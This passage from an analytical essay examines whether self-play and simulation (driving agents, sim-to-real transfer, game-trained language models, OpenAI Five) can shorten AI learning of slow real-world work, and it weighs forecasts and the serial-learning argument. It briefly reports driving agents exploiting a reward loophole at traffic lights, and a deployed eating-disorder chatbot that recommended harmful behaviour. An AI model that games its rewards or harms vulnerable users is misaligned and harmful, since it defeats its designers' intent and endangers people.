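Other attempts at self-play driving have done less well. The drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained drivers on a detailed map of a real city where the researchers hope to use them eventually (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). These drivers scored lower than Gigaflow's, partly because they exploited a loophole in the rewards at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

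The stop signs are an example of what self-play leaves out. Copies of a program may learn on their own not to hit one another, since both lose points in a collision, but they have no reason to stop at an empty junction unless someone puts that rule into the reward. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that self-play drivers may behave in ways people can't predict, and so may fail to coordinate with them safely. It proposes rewarding the drivers for behaving like a model trained on human driving, much as DeepMind kept AlphaStar close to human play.

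### From simulated roads to real ones

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation, and say that claims about physical driving should wait until someone has transferred such a policy to reality. Gigaflow also skips most of the perception problem, because its drivers receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, with some noise and missing information. A real car has to estimate these from cameras and other sensors.

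Few driving policies trained in simulators have been transferred to real vehicles. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) says this is because the policies often depend on information that a real vehicle lacks, such as a perfect overhead map of everything nearby, and because their steering and acceleration commands suit the simulator's physics rather than the car's. Its method converts the observations and the commands with separate components, and the paper reports running a simulator-trained policy on a full-size vehicle without further training on real roads.

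A neural network trained on real recordings can generate realistic traffic or camera images, and using it as the simulator might avoid the mismatch. *Sim2Real-AD* reports that such learned simulators had improved training and testing, but that the research it reviewed had not shown a policy transferring directly from one of them to a physical vehicle.

The successes are easier to interpret when the task is small. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) trained a small vehicle for 200,000 steps in a simulated copy of a laboratory corridor. With no further training, the real vehicle used its camera to steer around a cardboard obstacle in every trial, on a 4.5-metre course at up to 0.3 metres a second, well below walking pace. It wandered more from side to side than in simulation. The simulator only had to match one corridor and the movements of one slow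 vehicle, which is much easier than matching a city.

Designers can sometimes adapt a driving policy to a new city without collecting human examples there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains an existing policy by self-play in a simulator built from a map of the new city. This is a sensible use of compressed experience because a map captures much of what differs between cities, though it captures less of how local people drive.

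### Can games teach a language model to reason?

OpenAI Five could not have applied its skills to an unrelated task, if only because its inputs and outputs were specific to Dota 2. A language model reads and writes text whatever the task, so the same weights can play a game and answer a maths question. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-play at games would help a language model with maths.

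Their models played three small text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. They were rewarded only for the result of each game. Training included no maths problems and lasted 400 steps on eight GPUs. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly of maths and science. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 expert games.

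| Model | Average before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points. The other two had already had that training and gained only 2 and 1.4 points. This suggests that much of the base models' gain came from learning to work through a question and give a proper answer, which almost any suitable training might have taught them.

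The game results suggest the same thing. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against one of Google's Gemini models, while random moves won 24.5%, so it can hardly have been using whatever ability it had. After self-play on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across six games, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6%.

Self-play itself also seems to have helped. Models that practised against random opponents did not improve, and those that faced a fixed opponent gained less than those that faced themselves. Self-play also beat imitation for all five models. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for shared habits of reasoning, and found that the trained model went through possibilities case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions,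 so that habit carried over much less. The model had presumably seen both techniques in ordinary text before it played poker, so the games may have made it use them more often without teaching it anything new.

Training on simple poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games together. A game with only a handful of possible deals seems unlikely to contain enough mathematics to explain that gain.

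*Stratagem* (2026) criticises this kind of training for rewarding only the result of the game, because a model can win with a trick that is useless elsewhere. Its method adds a reward for reasoning abstract enough to apply outside the game, and it reports substantial gains in general reasoning, programming and maths, especially competition maths. This may well work better, but people again have to specify part of what the model should learn. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer beyond the training task as still "actively debated" for language models trained on maths and code, which have much more in common with the usual tests than tic-tac-toe does.

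A simulator for such games needs only a few exact rules, so it takes the fewest resources and is the most accurate of the simulators here. It can be this simple because the language model already has knowledge of maths. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no comparable knowledge of the world outside their games, so their simulators had to contain everything they would need.

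## Do fast simulated games show anything about slow real-world work?

Dota 2 players find out who has won after about 45 minutes. A restaurant owner may need a year to find out whether a new menu pays, and a drug company several years to find out whether a medicine works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that waits like these will keep machines from learning most jobs quickly. In a 2023 paper for a forecasting contest, they estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten things that would have to happen first. One of the ten is that somebody invents a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They put this at 40%, assuming that the basic algorithms already exist, and said that even this might be too high.

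### The argument from serial learning

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. People learn almost every important skill by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, in real time. For complex skilled work this takes 20 to 30 years.
2. Faster computers cannot shorten such a process, because the learner spends most of the time waiting for results. An AI chef that improves its technique after every soufflé needs as long as a person to bake a hundred of them.
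3. Machines are unlikely to need far fewer attempts than people. Evolution has put strong pressure on humans to develop quickly, yet they still take many times longer to grow up than almost any other animal. They also learn more from little information than existing algorithms do.
4. Game-playing agents got around the wait because they had accurate simulations or tasks with exact rules.
5. Most jobs offer neither, so someone would have to find a substitute for real-world practice in a huge variety of jobs, and do it within two decades.

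On this view, an AI system that arrived shortly before 2043 and could learn as well as a person would finish training as a chemist or lawyer around 2073. Only the first expert would take that long, because once one system knows as much as a chemistry graduate, its owners can copy it and send the copies to study every branch of chemistry at the same time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see three possible ways around the problem:

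- **Simulating the jobs.** Agents would practise in realistic simulations, as AlphaStar did. The difficulty is that there are so many jobs and that most are hard to simulate.
- **Recording people at work.** Cameras, and perhaps sensors on people's bodies, would collect a vast record of how people do things. A system could train on it as language models train on text.
- **Practising in the real world in parallel.** Many agents would work at once and update a shared model. They would learn less from each attempt, since this is like baking 100 soufflés from one bad recipe before changing it.

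They also concede that some parts of a skill can be learned in parallel. A chef with a hundred ovens can try a hundred ratios of ingredients in one afternoon, but can't make a hundred improvements that each build on the last. They picture a skill as a tree of smaller skills, in which many branches can be learned at once and only the long, sequential ones are hard to speed up.

The third step is the weakest. Evolution could never copy a brain and combine what the copies learned, so a long childhood is weak evidence about whether machines can learn this way. The first step also leaves out how much people learn from others. A medical student reads in an hour what took doctors decades to find out, and language models have been trained on much of the same material.

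The second and fourth steps hold up well. OpenAI Five still went through about 220,000 rounds of learning, and simulation only shortened each round.

### What the games supplied

Dota 2 and StarCraft II gave the agents five things that much real-world work lacks. For each, the table compares the games with a restaurant trying out a new menu.

| Condition | In the two games | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
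| Exact simulation | Agents trained on the game itself | Nobody can simulate the customers well |
| A clear winner | The software decides who has won | The owner has to weigh profit, reputation and staff |
| Free resets | A new game starts at once | Disappointed customers may not return |
| Harmless failure | A loss costs only computing time | A bad menu can close the business |
| Quick intermediate signals | Gold and towers, within seconds or minutes | Food sent back tonight, takings this week |

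Failure does no harm in a simulated game, an advantage that is easy to overlook. Each game of self-play has a loser, so copies of OpenAI Five lost hundreds of millions of games before the system beat OG, whereas a restaurant could not survive that many mistakes.

Resets also make it easier to tell what caused a result. In a simulator, engineers can replay the same position with one decision changed. A restaurant owner who changes the menu in June and earns more in July cannot rerun July with the old menu, and may credit the menu for an increase caused by the weather.

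Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar point about chess and Go, where taking an action and calculating the reward take almost no time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games, played 44 million games in nine hours. At that rate, an AI can learn very inefficiently and still overtake people within a day.

Berner and colleagues made a fairly modest claim about where OpenAI's methods would work, limiting their hypothesis to two-team contests that computers can simulate in huge numbers. Such a contest has a winner, and simulating it allows resets and makes failures harmless. But it doesn't necessarily provide quick feedback during play, which Berner and colleagues describe as important for successful training in Dota 2. Their hypothesis may therefore be slightly too broad even for games.

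Two leading advocates of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and AlphaStar co-author David Silver, also see a gap between these games and reality. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the successes of an "era of simulation", but say that agents of that era never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards.

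### If every outcome took six months

Suppose OpenAI Five had been learning a job in which the results of a decision take six months to appear, and that each of its 220,000 parameter versions had to wait for the results of the one before. Training would take

220,000 × 0.5 years = 110,000 years.

This is a fair estimate if the training method is applied to slow work unchanged, but it's much too pessimistic as a forecast. OpenAI Five's value function could evaluate unfinished games, so about 75 new versions appeared in the time that one game took. If an agent could also make 75 useful updates in every six months of work, the 110,000 years would shrink to about 1,500.

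Running more trials at once might help further. By a rough estimate from OpenAI's batch-size measurements, unlimited parallel play would have cut the number of steps about ninefold. If the two savings multiply, that would leave about 160 years.

Starting with a model that already knows a lot would reduce the experience needed more than any other change. OpenAI Five began with random play and had to discover that towers matter. The language models that learned from tic-tac-toe and simple poker trained for only 400 steps, because they could already read, follow rules and do some arithmetic.

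| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 220,000 updates, each waiting six months | 110,000 years |
| 220,000 updates, 75 in every six months | about 1,500 years |
| The same, with nine times fewer updates | about 160 years |
| 400 updates, each waiting six months | 200 years |
| 400 updates, 75 in every six months | under 3 years |

The last row is a guess about what is possible. Those 400 steps brought modest gains from games that take seconds, and nobody knows how many updates it would take to teach a pretrained model to run a restaurant. The answer could be centuries or a few years, depending on the number of updates and how many of them can happen before the results are known. Dota 2 and StarCraft II provide evidence mainly about how many updates can happen before the results are known.

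People do well on the first. The apprentice builder who gets one lesson a year becomes competent after perhaps twenty, because each lesson changes a lot. One cracked foundation can lead to a new rule about clay, a question to an older colleague and a different design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology, as saying that a radiologist needs to see a rare condition only once to recognise it later. By contrast, a gradient step changes a network very slightly, and PPO is designed to keep that change small.

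*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from 2025, compares AlphaStar's 60,000 years of self-play with 23 years of practice for a professional. The 23 years are deliberately generous, since they assume the player practises 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. By that comparison, people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times as fast. The 60,000 years look too high for the final version of AlphaStar. Each of its agents played roughly 1,100 to 2,200 years, or 50 to 100 times the 23 years, and all twelve together played about 600 to 1,100 times as much. The gap is still very large, especially since no real player has practised for anything like 23 years without a break.

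The essay's other argument applies even more to slow work. StarCraft II strategies keep changing, so a program that needs centuries of play to learn something new will fall behind. Restaurant customers' tastes change too, so if an agent needs ten years of results to learn what they like, many of those results will be out of date.

A model can get more out of each result by learning without changing its weights. A language model that reads a report on why the last menu failed can act on it the same day, as long as the report stays in the text it is working from. Silver and Sutton count both this and weight changes as learning from experience. The robot hand did something similar when its memory adjusted to a particular cube. This kind of learning does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds, but the model must already know enough to understand what went wrong.

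### Can early signals replace the final result?

Much of the saving in the table depends on the value function. In slow work, it would have to estimate how a project will turn out after seeing only the first week. Silver and Sutton expect such estimates to matter a great deal. They want agents to have streams of experience that continue for months or years, and they call for new ways to estimate value from unfinished streams.

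They also think rewards should come from measurable events in the world. They say language models have so far learned mostly from people's opinions of answers that no one has yet acted on, so a model cannot discover a better approach if its judges don't recognise it as better. A health assistant could instead learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. They suggest using a second network to combine these measurements into a reward, and changing that network when users say they are unhappy with the results, so that the agent does not improve one measurement at the expense of everything else.

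Much of this could work without waiting years, because some data, such as sleep data, arrive every morning. But an early signal is useful only if it predicts the outcomes people really want, and learning which signals do that requires final results.

Suppose an agent sells subscriptions. Past records show that 70% of new customers are still paying six months later, so its value function counts each sale as 0.7 of a lasting customer. The agent tries steep discounts, and weekly sales rise from 100 to 150. The estimate rises from 70 lasting customers to 105, so training makes discounts more common. But only 40% of people who come for a discount stay, so the true number has fallen to 60. The agent can't learn this until the first of these customers have had six months to leave. If it updates once a week, it will have made 26 updates in the wrong direction by then.

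OpenAI Five's value function made mistakes too, and a game's final result arrived about 75 versions of the agent after the game began. The value function could recover because 180 days of training allowed about 2,900 consecutive games, each with thousands of others running in parallel. Final results kept correcting it as the agent changed. A subscription business gets only ten such corrections in five years if each has to follow from the one before.

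Running more copies helps with part of this. If ten thousand sales agents tried different offers, the company would know after six months which of those offers bring in lasting customers, but not how the improved agent's next offers would do. Old records have the same limitation, though a company with twenty years of them would at least start with a value function that is accurate for ordinary cases.

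### Can separate copies pool what they learn?

Every couple of seconds, the system pooled what OpenAI Five's copies had learned by averaging the weight changes computed from their games. If the change to a weight was an increase of 3 from one batch of games and a decrease of 1 from another, the weight rose by 1 (before scaling).

Averaging loses information when lessons conflict. If a sales agent in one country learns to be direct with customers while its copy in another country learns to be indirect, the average agent may be neither. But if the network's input includes the country, training can tie each style to the right one. OpenAI Five needed something like this to play 17 heroes with one network.

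The method also depends on all copies starting from almost the same network and changing only a little. If copies learn separately for six months, they may use the same internal units for different purposes, and averaging their weights could damage each copy's skills. It is safer to train one network on the records from all the copies.

A chef who spends six months in another kitchen can pass on only what he remembers and can put into words, but an AI copy can hand over everything it observed, what it did and how likely it was to do something else. AlphaStar's correction for old data needed those probabilities.

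Even complete records are in some ways less useful than an agent's own practice. They show what happened after the choices a copy made, but not what would have happened after other choices. The copy may also have acted in situations the new agent would never reach. This is why OpenAI Five constantly needed fresh games, even though it had a huge number of old ones.

Attempts to combine very different skills in one system have had mixed results. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls that training a DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another, though DeepMind had hoped it would help. He adds that a program with superhuman skill at Go could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. Language models are the main counterexample. A single network learns about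 Greek philosophy, particle physics and pop culture from text written by millions of people, and what it learns about one subject often helps with another.

There's no general reason why lessons from separate copies couldn't be combined in one model, but some lessons have to be learned before others. Suppose a job consists of twelve skills that each take six months to learn. A single learner who takes them one at a time needs six years. If no skill depends on another, twelve copies need six months, plus the time to combine the results. If the longest chain of skills that build on one another has four skills, the copies need two years.

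This weakens the soufflé argument considerably. A person's 20 to 30 years of learning include many subjects that could be learned in parallel, so the longest sequential chain must be shorter than the total. How much shorter is hard to say and surely varies from job to job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also admit they don't know how much time parallel practice would save.

### Could better simulators remove the wait?

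These workarounds would be unnecessary if someone could simulate a restaurant as well as OpenAI could run Dota 2. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* explains why such a simulation is hard to build. It responds to a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that an AI could train in a simulated world as it does on a simulated chess board, because the real world follows the rules of physics just as chess follows its own rules.

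The essay accepts this for simple physical tasks, such as turning a Rubik's Cube, but not for designing a rocket. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers must decide what to leave out. Real rockets fail because someone ordered a part that cannot stand the heat, or because fuel sloshed in a tank and pushed the rocket off course. An engineer who knows enough about such a fault to put it into the simulator could usually avoid it in the real rocket. The simulator will not include faults that nobody has thought of.

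Running a company or negotiating a contract is harder still, because success depends on what other people do. A developer could have language models play the customers and the other side's lawyers. But then the agent would learn to deal with language models, much as OpenAI Five learned to deal with opponents that fought as readily as it did.

The rocket example is convincing about unknown faults but less so about known ones. An engineer who knows that fuel can slosh still has to find out which of a thousand tank designs handles it best, and a simulator that includes sloshing can test them all overnight. Simulation can't replace the crash that revealed the problem, but it can help engineers learn much more from it.

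Silver and Sutton propose that the agent learn its own simulator, which they call a world model. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant would use this model to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change. It would then compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model. Programmers wouldn't have to specify every detail by hand, but the agent would still have to wait for the user's body to respond before making each correction.

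Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even if AI helps to design a new drug, the trials "cannot be completed overnight". They think the slowness of physical experience may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, which puts them closer to the sceptics on this question than the title of their paper suggests. Understanding AI describes collecting real-world data as slow, laborious work that must come before a realistic simulator can be built. Silver and Sutton want agents to do much of that work.

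### Mathematics and code: fast checks without a game

Since 2024, mathematics and programming have been a good test of whether quick feedback is what matters. Neither is a contest between two teams, but a computer can check a formal proof or run a program within seconds or minutes.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. According to Silver and Sutton, it then produced about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Nothing is lost when an attempt fails, the checker's verdict is exact, and the next attempt can start at once. Training on Dota 2 has nearly the same conditions, with the game in place of the proof checker.

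Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works so well for training. It's easier to check a solution than to find one, so an AI can write many problems and answers, keep those that pass the check, and learn from them. Developers also build virtual environments where a model can try things, potentially billions of times.

AI systems have since begun to discover new proofs, so the 2025 essay on AlphaStar is out of date where it says that language models had not produced a single correct and original idea in any academic field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says progress in areas with checkable answers was one reason he changed his forecast. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers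 within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

These results support one claim by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who had named exactly specified symbolic tasks as the other case where machines learn quickly. The results also show that compressed experience works beyond two-team games, in work that people are paid to do. But they are weak evidence about slow work, because machines improved so quickly at mathematics and code under conditions that slow work does not offer.

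Even in these fields, some questions take years to answer. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but it may take mathematicians decades to find out whether a new concept was worth introducing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed conceptual breakthroughs that took up to a century to verify. Programming has a milder form of the same problem. Programmers can test today whether a program works, but a bad design causes trouble when someone tries to change the program two years later.

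Fast work could also speed up slow work indirectly. Transformer describes a scenario in which AI first automates AI research, where experiments run on computers, and then develops a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. Such an algorithm could learn new kinds of work from only a little real-world data. In the six-month example, fast feedback in one field would reduce the number of updates needed in all the others. This would remove the third step of the serial-learning argument, and it is probably the best reason to doubt that the wait will last as long as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect.

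Whether AI research will speed up enough is disputed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The researcher Ege Erdil gives different timelines for games and work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion published by Patel, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, but his median date for the automation of all work is 2040. The other participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027.

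### How much a long task teaches a language model

Long tasks are also expensive to learn from. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compared how much information a language model receives in two kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in existing text. Each token gives it up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits later on. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

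When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on a task it either solves or fails, it gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. Ord says a long chain of reasoning takes over 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at the longest tasks of 2025 takes perhaps a million. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

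An attempt also yields a full bit only when the success rate is about 50%. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time gets about 0.08 bits of information from an average attempt, because the result is rarely surprising. This is a problem for jobs where 99% is not good enough.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn. Some information is also more useful than the rest, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does. Partial credit could also raise the limit, as OpenAI Five's shaped reward did by giving the agent feedback every few seconds instead of once a game.

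Ord cites Steve Newman's warning that a model practising on month-long projects would receive only one bit a month, and so would improve slowly. That is right for a single agent, but ten thousand agents with a project each could receive up to ten thousand bits in the same month. The developer would have to pay for ten thousand projects, and would still have to wait a month before the next version could try anything different.

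Ord also used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that a developer has to increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the improvement that comes from letting a model think 100 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both objections are reasonable, so the 10,000-fold figure should not carry much weight in a forecast. It also does not measure slow feedback.

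Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well, and Ord's explanation is that it produces depth without much breadth. He told 80,000 Hours that it took programs beyond human skill in Go, StarCraft and Dota because very good play could be rated objectively, but that the resulting systems were narrow. "Beyond human skill" is a generous description of AlphaStar. If Ord is right, a model could learn a slow job in depth only by practising that job or something very like it, and skill gained in fast domains would carry over less than the success in mathematics might lead people to hope.

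### Agents in real use

Testing AI in real organisations takes time, as does learning from them, because the results of their work are slow to appear. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Patel uses the assessment as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the leading companies. Three months is long enough to see whether researchers finish more work, but it may be too short to see whether they chose the right projects.

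AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because much of it is code, and small experiments can finish within hours or days. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could simply take over all office work. One reader told him that he used AI at work every day but saw nothing like the progress Patel described. That is a single anecdote, but both accounts could be accurate if quick feedback is common in AI laboratories and rare elsewhere.

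Deployment could in principle become the parallel practice that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list as their third way around the problem. A popular model already works for a very large number of people at once. In 2025, however, Silver and Sutton wrote that language models typically carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. A model that helps a restaurant owner plan a menu in January usually receives no information about how the year went. For the model to learn from the outcome, the developer would need the owner's accounts in December, permission to use them, and some way to tell how much of the result was due to the advice.

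Real use does reveal some mistakes quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a charity that built a chatbot to advise people with eating disorders. According to the charity, the chatbot gave no harmful advice in thousands of test conversations. But within days of the launch it was recommending behaviour that would make anorexia worse, and the charity shut it down. The testers had evidently not written to it the way real patients did. The harm was visible in the conversations. If the advice had sounded sensible and left patients slightly worse off a year later, even a million conversations in the first week would not have revealed the harm.
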